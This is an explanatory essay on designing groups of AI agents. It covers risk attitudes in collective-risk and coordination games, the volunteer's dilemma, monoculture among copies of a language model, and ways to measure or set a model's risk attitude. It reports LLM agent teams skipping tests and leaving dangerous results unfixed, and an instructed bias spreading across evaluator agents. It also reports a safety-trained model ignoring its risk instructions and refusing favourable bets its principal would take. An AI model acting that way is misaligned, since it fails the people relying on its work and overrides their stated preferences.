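Merhej and colleagues tested payments from high-risk agents to low-risk ones, to give the safe agents in the extreme case a reason to contribute. If a group reaches its target, every high-risk agent pays 20% of its initial wealth into a fund, which the low-risk agents that contributed share equally. With three agents of each kind and all the low-risk ones contributing, each low-risk agent contributes 10% of its wealth and gets 20% back.

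| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that reach the target | 27% | 96% |
| Contribution rate, low-risk agents | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Contribution rate, high-risk agents | 58% | about 50% |
| Remaining wealth, low-risk agents | 100% | 109% |
| Remaining wealth, high-risk agents | 49% | 72% |
| Remaining wealth, everyone | 74% | 90% |

Both halves gain, and more groups succeed than the 80% that do when everyone faces the same risk. But this doesn't show that a difference in risk is useful, because the uniform population had no payments or other incentives. The advantage in wealth is also small. A uniform population in which agents contribute 60% of the time and 80% of groups succeed would keep about 87% of its wealth, 3 percentage points less.

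Some of the payments' benefit also comes from correcting the learning rule. If every high-risk agent contributed every time, as in the theoretical equilibrium, these agents would keep about 78% of their wealth without paying anyone, compared with 72% after the payments. The population as a whole would keep about 89%, almost as much as with the payments. For agents that can work this out, the payments would mainly move money to the half of the population that was already safe.

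The simulations also assume the agreement is already in place, so the agents don't negotiate the size of the payment and can't refuse to pay after the danger has passed. Real agents would need an enforceable contract for this, just as they would for sharing risk efficiently.

### Unequal wealth

Wealth differences also reduce success in this game, but for another reason. In the Merhej simulations of inequality, 20% of the agents held half the wealth. Total contributions were about the same as in an equal population, yet groups failed up to twice as often. A rich agent's contribution covered 83% of the target and a poor agent's about 20%, so a group of six poor agents needed five members to contribute. About a quarter of groups contained only poor agents, and at a 30% risk more than 95% of these failed. The poor therefore lost more than the rich, and inequality grew.

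Inequality that lowers success in small groups can raise it in large ones. At a 30% risk, success in equal populations fell from 85% in groups of two to about 40% in groups of 20, because coordination became harder. In unequal populations, it stayed near 50% at every group size, because larger groups were more likely to include a rich agent.

### When the agents' risk attitudes differ

All these agents share a logarithmic utility, which makes them very cautious. It corresponds to a power function with an exponent close to 0, applied to all of the agent's wealth.

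The formula gives a rough idea of what would happen if attitudes did vary. Suppose everyone faces a 50% risk, but some agents are risk-neutral because they learn from changes in money instead of its logarithm. A population of neutral agents would succeed 69% of the time, compared with 77% for cautious agents, which learn from the logarithm. If half were neutral and half cautious, the figure would be 73%, the average of the two. Under this learning rule, mixing attitudes would therefore have no effect beyond averaging the two success rates, and a mixed population would do worse than a cautious one.

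Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, do vary the curvature of utility. Their agents play the linear public-goods game, where a factor f multiplies the pool. An agent's utility is

(return from the pool)^β + money kept.

They interpret β as a risk attitude, on the same scale as the exponents used so far. Four agents from a population of 20 play ten rounds at a time, and each uses a neural network to estimate its future returns. The factor f varies between 0.5 and 6.5. When f is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total money. Between 1 and 4, it helps the group but costs the contributor money. Above 4, the contributor gains too.

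In uniform populations with β = 1, agents learned to contribute when f was above 4 and to keep their money when f was below 1. With β = 0.5, they contributed very little in any game, even the profitable ones. With β at 2 or more, they contributed much more in every game.

Orzan and colleagues created the mixed populations by drawing each agent's β from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, 2 or 3. With the smallest spread, contributions stayed low at f = 0.5 and 1.5, and the agents failed to reach the cooperation that uniform neutral agents had achieved at f = 6.5. As the spread increased, average contributions rose in every game. When agents could see f only imprecisely, they contributed more in the games where contributing wasn't worthwhile, but about the same in the others.

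The rise probably comes from having more very bold agents rather than from variety itself. In a normal distribution with a mean of 1, about 2% of values exceed 2 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but 31% do if it is 2 and 37% if it is 3. Populations whose agents all share the same value above 2 already contribute heavily. Contributing more isn't always an improvement, because at f = 0.5 every coin in the pool becomes half a coin.

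A more basic problem with treating β as a risk attitude is that it changes choices even when nothing is uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, two players have 4 coins each and f is 2.5, so each receives exactly 10 if both contribute. An agent with β = 0.5 values that 10 at about 3.2, so it would rather keep its 4 coins. With β = 3 and f = 0.5, an agent prefers a sure 2 from the pool to a sure 4 in hand. β measures how much the agent values money from the pool compared with money it kept, so the experiment is weak evidence about mixing risk attitudes.

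### Bold and cautious learners who need to coordinate

*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) provides a cleaner test, with agents that differ only in risk attitude. It models risk attitude with the same exponential utility as in the festival-stall example. Two agents meet at random, and each chooses a risky or a safe action. If both choose the risky action, each gets 4. If both choose the safe one, each gets 2. If they choose differently, the agent that chose the risky action gets 0 and the other gets 3.

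A risk-neutral agent takes the risk if more than 67% of the population does. In the paper's main example, 30% of the agents are bold and need only 2%, while the other 70% are cautious and need 88%. These attitudes would make a coin toss for 4 or nothing worth about 3.65 to the bold agents and 1.13 to the cautious ones.

Agents reconsider their choices one at a time. Each picks whatever suits it best given what the others are doing, with a small chance of a mistake. In a population of 100 where everyone chooses the safe action, three mistakes are enough to produce a split in which the bold agents take the risk and the cautious ones don't. Undoing the split takes 28 mistakes, and getting from the split to the outcome where everyone gets 4 takes 58. When mistakes are rare, the population therefore spends nearly all its time split.

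The average payoff in the split is 1.97, compared with 2 in a population of only cautious agents and 4 in a population of only bold agents. The bold agents average 1.2, because they usually meet someone who plays safe, while the cautious agents average 2.3. If a designer had assigned these attitudes, the principals with bold agents would be worse off than if every agent were cautious.

Making more of the agents bold can work. Mohammadi and colleagues start with 100 neutral agents, who all settle on the safe action, and calculate how many a designer would have to make equally bold. With 34, all 100 take the risk and get 4, including the 66 that stay neutral. In large populations, changing less than about 4% of the agents has no effect, and changing between 4% and a third produces the split, which is worse than changing none. Making a smaller group even bolder doesn't help, because the neutral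 agents respond to how many others take the risk.

But a uniform population would also settle on the risky action if every agent were mildly bold, valuing the coin toss at slightly more than 2.53 instead of the neutral 2. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds the same general pattern in uniform populations, where boldness favours the outcome with the highest payoff and caution favours the one with the best worst case. Mixing risk attitudes is therefore useful here mainly to a designer who controls only some of the agents.

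Caution encourages contributing in the collective-risk game, where contributing resembles insurance, but discourages cooperation in a coordination game, where cooperating is the gamble. For example, two partners might get 4 each if both cooperate, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and an agent that plays safe always gets 2. A risk-neutral agent then cooperates if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. For a cautious agent with a utility exponent of 0.5, the threshold is 71%.

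Learning makes that threshold harder to stay above. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that adjust to each other as they learn. Each occasionally tries the safe action to explore, and its partner can't distinguish this from a lasting change in strategy. The partner then cooperates less, which leads the first agent to cooperate less too. Once either agent's cooperation falls below the threshold, both can settle permanently on the safe action, although cooperating would still be an equilibrium. Making the agents value payoffs more cautiously raises the threshold and makes this collapse more likely.

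Cautious agents do have one advantage in these games, which is that they lose less when a partner behaves erratically. In the simulations of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), bolder pairs earned a total of about 60 and more cautious pairs only about 20. But with an erratic partner, the bolder agents lost much of their return, while the cautious ones, already playing safe, lost little.

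Ganguly and colleagues get some of both benefits by changing how the agents learn, without changing how they value payoffs. Their agents keep a running estimate of how predictable the partner is and adjust their behaviour in smaller steps when the partner is unpredictable, so a few odd moves do less damage. Agents trained this way kept cooperating nearly all the time at noise levels that made ordinary learners stop, though they still failed when the partner's behaviour changed too drastically. A designer can therefore make agents slower to stop cooperating without giving them a risk attitude that their principals don't share.

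## When does having identical agents cause a group to fail?

In the coordination game with bold and cautious learners, mixed attitudes did harm because everyone gained by choosing the same action. Other tasks reward agents for acting differently. If the six shopkeepers need someone to book a builder, one booking is enough and five more waste money. If two builders can each take three jobs, it is a problem if all six agents choose the same builder. Identical agents have trouble acting differently because whatever leads one of them to an option tends to lead the others there too.

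### When one volunteer is enough

The volunteer's dilemma is the standard model of a task that needs only one person. Each player decides whether to act, and acting lowers that player's payoff by 4. If at least one player acts, everyone gains 10, and if nobody does, everyone gets nothing. A player who acts therefore ends with 6 for certain, while one who holds back ends with either 10 or nothing.

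The group does best if exactly one player acts, but identical agents that can't communicate have no way to decide which one. In the only equilibrium where they all behave alike, each decides at random whether to act. In a pair, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent if the other acts 60% of the time, because a 60% chance of 10 is worth the same as the certain 6 from acting. So each holds back 40% of the time, and neither acts in 16% of cases. In a group of six risk-neutral agents, each holds back 83% of the time, and nobody acts in about 33% of cases.

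Caution helps here because acting is the safe choice. An agent with utility exponent *a* is willing to hold back only if the probability that the other acts is at least 0.6^*a*. This threshold is 60% for a risk-neutral agent and 77% for a risk-averse agent with an exponent of 0.5.

| Pair | Neither acts | Exactly one acts | Both act | Average total money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponents 1 and 1 | 16% | 48% | 36% | 12.0 |
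| Exponents 0.75 and 0.75 | 10.1% | 43% | 46% | 12.5 |
| Exponents 0.5 and 1 | 9.0% | 45% | 46% | 12.7 |
| Exponents 0.5 and 0.5 | 5.1% | 35% | 60% | 12.8 |
| Any pair with an agreed volunteer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 16.0 |

Paradoxically, the more cautious agent in the mixed pair volunteers less often. In this equilibrium, each agent must act just often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and holding back. The cautious agent needs a reliable partner before it will hold back, so the neutral agent acts 77% of the time. The neutral agent will accept a less reliable partner, so the cautious one acts only 60% of the time. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) derives the same result for players with different costs. For example, if three bystanders see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, each non-swimmer is more likely than the swimmer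 to jump in at equilibrium.

The mixed pair fails slightly less often than an identical pair with the same average exponent, but this again depends on the choice of average. An identical pair with the same average 1/a has an exponent of 0.67 and fails only 8.3% of the time. Two cautious agents fail less often still. Even in the comparison most favourable to mixing attitudes, it adds only 0.2 to the pair's money, while agreeing on a volunteer adds 3.5.

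The theory predicts that as a group grows, each player will act less often and the group will fail more often. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support the first prediction but typically not the second. *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* found that people in need got help sooner when the group was larger. It attributes this to a mix of altruistic and selfish bystanders, since a larger group is more likely to include an altruist. The variety that helps here is in concern for others, which a designer can't supply by changing an agent's attitude to risk.

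### Differences that settle who acts

A difference between agents can solve the whole problem if they all know about it and use it to decide who acts. In the mixed pair, the cautious agent is the natural volunteer. It is as willing to act as a risk-neutral agent whose cost of acting is 2.25 instead of 4. Experiments in which players have different costs therefore give some idea of what visible differences in caution might do.

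Diekmann gave 328 students in Mannheim a version with a benefit of 100 points and analysed the 301 who understood the payoffs. Each student saw their own costs and the other players'. Diekmann didn't match the students with one another, so the last two columns of the table are calculated from how often each type of player acted.

| Costs in a pair | Cheaper player acts | Costlier player acts | Exactly one acts | Neither acts |
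|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 61% | 61% | 48% | 15% |
| 40 and 50 | 67% | 45% | 52% | 18% |
| 10 and 50 | 95% | 19% | 78% | 4% |
| 20 and 80 | 84% | 7% | 79% | 15% |

With costs of 20 and 80, the player with the lower cost should act 20% of the time in the paradoxical equilibrium, and the other player 80%. The students did almost the reverse. But a small difference in cost barely helped, and the results for groups of five were unclear. A single player with a cost of 40 among four with a cost of 50 acted 30% of the time, about as often as players in a group with equal costs. *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, by Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, also found that players don't always settle on having the player with the lowest cost volunteer, even when theory favours that outcome.

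Unequal costs can help a group settle who acts, especially with practice. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) ran an experiment with 252 students in which one player could steal 50 from each of two or five others. Any victim could pay to get everyone's money back. In some groups this cost every victim 25, and in others it cost one victim 25 and the rest 35. When costs were equal, each victim was less likely to pay in the larger groups. When they were unequal, the victim with the lower cost came to be the only one who paid. At first that victim paid less often in the larger groups, but after repeated rounds the rate was equally high in both sizes.

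A difference between players apparently has to mean something to them before it leads one of them to become the regular volunteer. In *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet, 2021), groups of three played 48 rounds. When one player had a lower cost of volunteering, that player volunteered alone in sustained runs covering 30% of the rounds, or 54% if the computer chose the low-cost player afresh each round. When the only difference was that one player's decision field was pink instead of blue, the pink player never became the regular volunteer, and the players mostly took turns.

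A pink field that moves at random each round is a shared random signal. Following it would produce exactly one volunteer each round and spread the cost evenly over time. But people followed it in sustained runs in only 18% of rounds. The experimenters had told them who was pink, but not that the pink player should act. A designer of software agents can write that rule into every agent, and then a shared coin toss gives a pair the full 16 even if both agents have the same risk attitude.

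In larger groups, a visible difference in attitude can help even if it only narrows down who might act. Suppose three of six agents are neutral and three are cautious, with an exponent of 0.5. In one equilibrium, the neutral agents always hold back and the cautious ones act at random, so the group fails because nobody acts 10.7% of the time. Six cautious agents that all behave alike fail 16.7% of the time. If three of those six were labeled as the ones to hold back, the group would also fail 10.7% of the time. The improvement comes from having fewer possible volunteers, and the difference in attitude only marks which agents they are.

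Risk attitudes are also an unfair label if they never change, because the cautious agent's principal loses 4 every time while the others lose nothing. Principals would then have a reason to send agents that look bold, as they did in bargaining.

### Copies that get in each other's way

Another difficulty is that two copies of a language model tend to give the same answer even when they are trying not to. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group only had to give a valid answer, another was rewarded for matching an unseen partner, and a third was rewarded for differing from one. Each model answered each question 50 times under each condition, for 28,800 responses in all.

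| Chance that two players give the same answer | People | Two copies of one model | Any two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models respond to the incentives, and they are much better than people at matching. But copies that try to differ still collide almost seven times as often as people do. The models seem to understand the task, since their written reasoning is mostly about choosing something obscure, but copies that follow the same reasoning can arrive at the same obscure city. They don't collide for lack of answers, because they could easily list many valid ones.

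Ballestero and colleagues then tried several ways to make the copies behave differently. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced collisions but also made copies worse at matching. Telling each model that it faced an identical copy reduced collisions by only 2 percentage points. They also gave the models personas based on the human participants' age, occupation and other traits, which is the closest of these changes to giving agents different temperaments. Personas brought copies closer to human behaviour, though copies still collided more often than people did. Among pairs drawn from all the models, personas didn't reduce collisions and made matching harder.

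The copies collided less often when they followed different procedures. When both listed up to 100 answers and then chose one at random, they collided 12% of the time. When one copy used the list and the other answered directly, the rate fell to 4%, the same as for people. Two agents built on the same model can therefore avoid most collisions if they have different instructions, without changing their risk attitudes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may differ for newer models.

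### Failing together

Similar agents can also fail at the same time. Suppose each of six agents has a 10% chance of overlooking that a builder's licence is fake. All six overlook it once in a million cases if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies that make the same mistakes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

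Similarity helps when all the agents have to agree. Suppose a contract needs six signatures and each agent wrongly refuses 10% of good contracts. Agents that err independently will block 47% of good contracts, while identical agents will block only 10%, because they all refuse the same ones. A designer therefore needs to know whether the group needs only one agent to decide correctly or all of them.

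Agents that start out with different views may still converge. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied panels of three or four language-model agents that scored computer code, job applicants or scientific papers over five rounds, seeing one another's assessments after each round. Each agent had its own role, such as security reviewer or theorist. In most setups, the variance of their scores fell by at least half, and the panel's average changed less than a fifth as much by the last round as it had at first.

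Falling variance alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong, because sensible reviewers who share evidence should also move closer together. The stronger evidence is what happened to the decisions:

- In 280 coding tasks, review cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But some kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds in code that the panel rated as fit to use, and many of these were the same for different models.
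- In hiring, Ganesh and colleagues instructed one evaluator to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The bias spread to the other evaluators and remained after the instruction was gone.
- In reviews of 1,950 conference submissions, the gap between the average scores of favoured and disfavoured research areas widened.

Neither rerunning the panels with different random seeds nor mixing models from different developers solved these problems. Pairing different models did help in the study by Ballestero and colleagues, where it reduced collisions from 27% to 8%, but those models only had to name different cities, which requires only different habits. Catching a security flaw requires at least one model to recognise it, so using different base models helps only to the extent that their blind spots differ.

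Giving agents different risk attitudes has a similar limit. Suppose each of six agents can withdraw 40 from a joint project or stay in and receive 60 if it succeeds. The project has a 90% chance of success if at least three agents stay, and otherwise fails. As in the earlier choice, risk-neutral agents stay if they estimate the chance of success to be at least about 67%, while cautious agents with an exponent of 0.5 require about 82%. Both types would stay if they knew the true chance, but their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table shows how often too many agents leave.

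| Group | All use one shared estimate | Each makes a separate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six cautious | 20% | 1.8% |
| Three cautious, three neutral | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| Six neutral | 1.0% | below 0.001% |

When agents share an estimate, mixing their risk attitudes prevents most of the mass withdrawals, but making them all risk-neutral works equally well. However, neutral agents would stay in some projects that cautious principals would rather leave. Giving cautious agents separate estimates achieves most of the improvement without changing their attitudes. This wouldn't work if six copies of an agent all read the same forecast, because they would still share one estimate.

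Giving agents different information can also improve their decisions directly. Ballestero and colleagues describe two firms choosing from the same pool of applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If both firms' agents read only CVs, they make the same errors, and 69% of the people they hire are highly productive. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, 73% of the hires are highly productive, although neither source is better.

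### Giving one agent the job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of roles among language-model agents. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, and repeated the comparison with five Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their two goals, catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, couldn't both be met.

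The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. More capable models therefore don't reliably make better teams.

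On the sepsis task, a single agent's safety score was on average 24 points higher than a team's. Most of this gap came from diffusion of responsibility, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed dangerous results less often and were less likely to fix them. After a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours, the gap was only 4 points. Diffusion of responsibility explained the news task less well, and consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

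Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average change in the sepsis safety score compared with an ordinary team and how much of that change the three behaviours explain.

| Change | Gain in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
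| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 | 62% |

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't either. The safety lead helped, perhaps because it had a clear job and permission to change any file. The specialised reviewers studied by Ganesh and colleagues had different viewpoints, but none of them was responsible for the result, which may be why they still converged. A lead alone didn't fully close the gap, and its effect was uneven on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

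The written specification resembles a general increase in caution. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found problems, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents' decisions more conservative. The specification helped less than naming a lead, and doing both worked best. No team deliberately mixed risk attitudes, so the experiment doesn't measure what such a mix would add, but it shows that a team of identical models can improve greatly when one member has a different responsibility.

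If one agent is named as the volunteer, the others may do nothing when it fails. If the agent that books the builder is down 5% of the time, the shopkeepers have no builder 5% of the time. A second agent that steps in after a deadline reduces this to 0.25% if the two fail independently. If both run on the same model and the same fault stops them, the backup doesn't help.

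## Can a language model be given a risk attitude and keep to it?

In the calculations so far, a designer picks an agent's exponent and the agent acts on it. A language model has no exponent to set, so researchers have to infer its risk attitude from its choices. Developers can make a model bolder or more cautious, even precisely in narrow tasks, but the resulting attitude often changes with the wording, the stakes or the task.

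### Measuring a model's attitude

The most direct test uses lotteries. A researcher offers the model a choice between a 50% chance of $1,000 and a sure amount, then raises the sure amount until the model switches to it. The amount at which it switches is its certainty equivalent. Because models answer with some randomness, researchers usually ask each question many times.

Other tests measure how much a model will put at risk. In *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), each of 50 models had $10 and could stake any part of it on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of gaining two and a half times as much. A dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent stakes all $10. An agent with an exponent of 0.5, applied to its total money after the bet, stakes only about $1.30. Mistral 7B, a small older model, staked $5.65 on average, which corresponds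 to an exponent of about 0.88.

A third method fits a utility curve to hundreds of choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered 12 models pairs of investments, each described by its average return and standard deviation in per cent. They assumed that a model values an investment at

average return − β × (standard deviation² + average return²).

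A risk-neutral model has a β of 0, and a more cautious one has a higher β. For open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster read the strength of each preference from the scores the model gave to the possible answers "A" and "B", so they didn't need repeated answers.

### The attitudes models start with

All 12 models were risk-averse, but the highest β was nearly four times the lowest. Suppose one investment returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and a second has a standard deviation of 25%. A risk-neutral agent would choose the second if its average return were above 5%. By the formula, the least cautious model, Qwen 3 8B, would require an average of 6.7%, and the most cautious, Ministral 3 8B, would require 12.4%. Changing the model behind a company's agents could therefore change how cautious they are, even if their instructions stay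 the same.

Earlier studies found a wider mixture of risk attitudes. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were risk-neutral. Ouyang and colleagues studied 50 models, many of them small, and found that they ranged from very cautious to risk-seeking.

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) is the broadest measurement of recent models. The study tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and kept the 29 that answered competently and consistently. These were slightly more cautious than the 547 people in the study and varied less, so agents left at their defaults would probably differ less in risk attitude than the people they act for. More capable models also answered more consistently, so such measurements may become more informative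 as models improve.

Some of this caution may be a side effect of training models to behave well. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on up to 178 question-and-answer pairs to make their replies more harmless, helpful and honest. A 10% improvement on ethics questions reduced risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Mistral, which started with the fewest ethical constraints, cut its average stake from $5.65 to $1.05, as if its exponent had fallen from 0.88 to 0.40.

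With $100 to invest, the retrained Mistral staked nothing, although it had staked about $59 before retraining. The bet was favourable, so an agent with a power utility function would have staked at least a little, whatever its exponent. The training may have produced something closer to a rule against gambling than a higher degree of caution. An agent with such a rule would refuse small, favourable risks that its cautious principal would take.

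### Why one test doesn't predict another

Fish and colleagues also checked whether standard tests predict what models do in ordinary use. They asked each model survey questions, such as how likely it would be to take a skydiving class, and had it choose between lotteries. They then had it advise people on real dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career.

The surveys predicted how risky the advice was, but the lotteries didn't. A model that scored one point higher on a seven-point survey recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often. Grok 4.20 gave skydiving a 6 and GPT-5.6 Terra gave it a 3. Grok's advice was about four times as likely as Terra's to be rated the riskier of the two. Five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, roughly fit the same pattern.

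One problem with the lotteries is that models often treat small ones as arithmetic exercises. When the prize was $10, the most common result was exactly what maximising the average payout would produce. Clear differences between models appeared only when the prize was at least $1,000. At those stakes, most Claude models looked relatively cautious, although they had looked relatively bold in the surveys. A designer who tested an agent only on $10 gambles might conclude that it was risk-neutral and later find it cautious about a contract worth thousands.

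Models' choices depend on what is at stake as well as how much. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that adding a GPU cost to choices framed as the model's own moved Claude Opus 5 towards the sure amount but had no reliable effect on Claude Sonnet 5. When the models chose on someone else's behalf and the stakes were money, only Sonnet 5 shifted reliably. So two models from the same developer can respond to different features of a choice.

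The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. The next table shows the return that each of four models would require from the investment with a standard deviation of 25%, calculated from Buchanan and Foster's estimates. The three versions of the question contained the same numbers.

| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
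| Qwen 3 8B | 6.7% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 12.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |

Gemma's attitude hardly changed, while Llama went from cautious to almost risk-neutral. Asking models to reason before answering lowered Llama's required return from 10.6% to 7.8% but raised it from 9.7% to 11.1% for Gemma 2, an older model.

The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair of investments twice, in opposite orders. When one investment offered a higher return at a higher risk, the open-weight models picked the same position both times, and so a different investment, in 14% of cases. This rose to 42% when the two were almost equally attractive, but never happened when one was better on both return and risk. A negotiating partner could perhaps exploit this by choosing which of two similar offers to list first.

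Some apparent caution is a mistake. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is the best strategy whatever the others do, so even a cautious bidder has no reason to bid less. Yet the models bid between 0.5 and 5.3 too little on average, for items worth up to 49. When the price rose step by step and the models only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfall shrank to between 0.1 and 1.2.

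The models also wrote short plans before bidding, but these were a poor guide to how well they bid. Some prompts improved the bids without a matching improvement in the strategic understanding shown in the plans, while others changed the plans without improving the bids. If an agent writes that it will avoid risk, its designer should still check its offers.

### Telling a model how cautious to be

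The easiest way to set a risk attitude is to describe it in the prompt. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses seven levels of instruction, from an unconditional preference for certainty, through mild and strong versions, to an unconditional preference for the greatest possible gain. The levels set the direction of the risk attitude but not its exact strength, since "mild" could mean an exponent of 0.9 or 0.6. Liu, Tang and colleagues found in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that models given personas made reasonable choices in simple situations but did worse in more complex ones.

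Training can also override the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues told different versions of Mistral which risk attitude to adopt, then offered each one the same $10 bet. The table shows the average amount each version staked.

| Instruction | Original model | Trained to be harmless | Trained to be harmless, helpful and honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be risk-loving | $8.16 | $9.00 | $0 |
| Be risk-neutral | $7.16 | $4.39 | $0 |
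| Be risk-averse | $1.78 | $0.10 | $0 |

The first two versions shifted their stakes in the direction they were instructed to, though a truly risk-neutral agent would have staked $10. The third ignored its instructions. Mistral 7B is too old and small for us to infer much about current models from these amounts, but a designer can easily test for this failure by giving an agent opposite instructions and checking that its choices change.

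A model may not pick up its principal's risk attitude unless someone states it. Fish and colleagues also surveyed the people who wrote the dilemmas, and the writers' risk attitudes had no detectable effect on the advice they received. The estimate is imprecise, though, so the effect could still be as large as that of the model's own attitude. A company that wants its agents to share their principals' risk attitudes should therefore measure those attitudes rather than expect the model to infer them from a request.

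### Giving a model a formula

A more exact instruction gives the model a utility function, such as √x, and tells it to maximise average utility. This sets the model's risk attitude, but the model must still estimate the probabilities. In the earlier choice between 40 now and a chance of 60, an agent using √x should hold out only if the chance is above 82%. If the true chance is 70% but the model estimates 85%, it will wrongly hold out even though it applies the formula correctly.

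A designer could have the model estimate only the chance that the other side will accept, and have a few lines of ordinary code apply the exponent and decide whether to hold out. The code would apply the same exponent in every round, so only the model's estimates could drift. The designer would still have to list the possible outcomes and give each one a value, which is easy for the price of a bicycle but hard for a contract with many clauses.

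### Changing the model itself

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, can accurately produce a chosen risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose attitude had depended so much on wording. They trained one to be almost risk-neutral, with a β of 0.0001, and the other to be moderately cautious, with a β of 0.0045. On investments that were not in the training examples, the copies' measured β values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. In the earlier example, the cautious copy would require the intended return of 7.5%.

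The training also made the models treat identical options almost equally, whichever came first. Each training run took less than three hours. But the models only answered questions about investments, each with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether such preferences last when a model reasons at length or faces other kinds of decision. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared instructions, worked examples and further training, and found that further training controlled risk preferences most effectively and stably.

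Training a separate model for every principal would be impractical. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single model to follow a risk level that the user sets each time, including levels it was not trained on. The work it builds on mostly concerns preventing rare but harmful text, so the method would need separate tests on financial risks.

Developers can also find a pattern of internal activity associated with caution and strengthen or weaken it while the model runs. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), a model chose between a stock-market fund and US government bonds. Both written instructions and direct changes to its activity made it more cautious, but the direct changes adjusted its caution more smoothly. The instructions also activated unrelated concepts that could distort its economic reasoning.

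The pattern can come from contrasting words about risk with words about safety, or from the model's own choices between gambles, as in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025). The strength of the change has no natural unit, so the designer has to measure certainty equivalents to learn how much caution a setting produces. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model usually don't have.

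It is unclear whether an attitude set by any of these methods lasts through a long negotiation. The experiments above mostly test separate, short decisions. *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm* runs models with different risk profiles through many rounds, but they manage inventory, which is a different task from resisting another party's arguments. Fine-tuning seems more likely to last than an instruction, because it changes the model itself, whereas an instruction works only as long as it remains in the model's input.

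A developer could test whether an agent keeps its risk attitude by copying it at several points in a negotiation and asking each copy to choose between 40 now and a chance of getting 60, with the chance stated and varied. If the attitude hasn't changed, the copies should all switch from the 40 to the gamble at the same chance. The chance is stated so that a change in the agent's estimate of what the other side will accept isn't mistaken for a change in attitude.

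### What models do when they bargain

Language models have tended to make generous offers that other models rarely refuse. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players knew what each chip was worth to them, but only the range of what it could be worth to the others. They took turns proposing nine trades in all, and earned the increase in the value of their chips.

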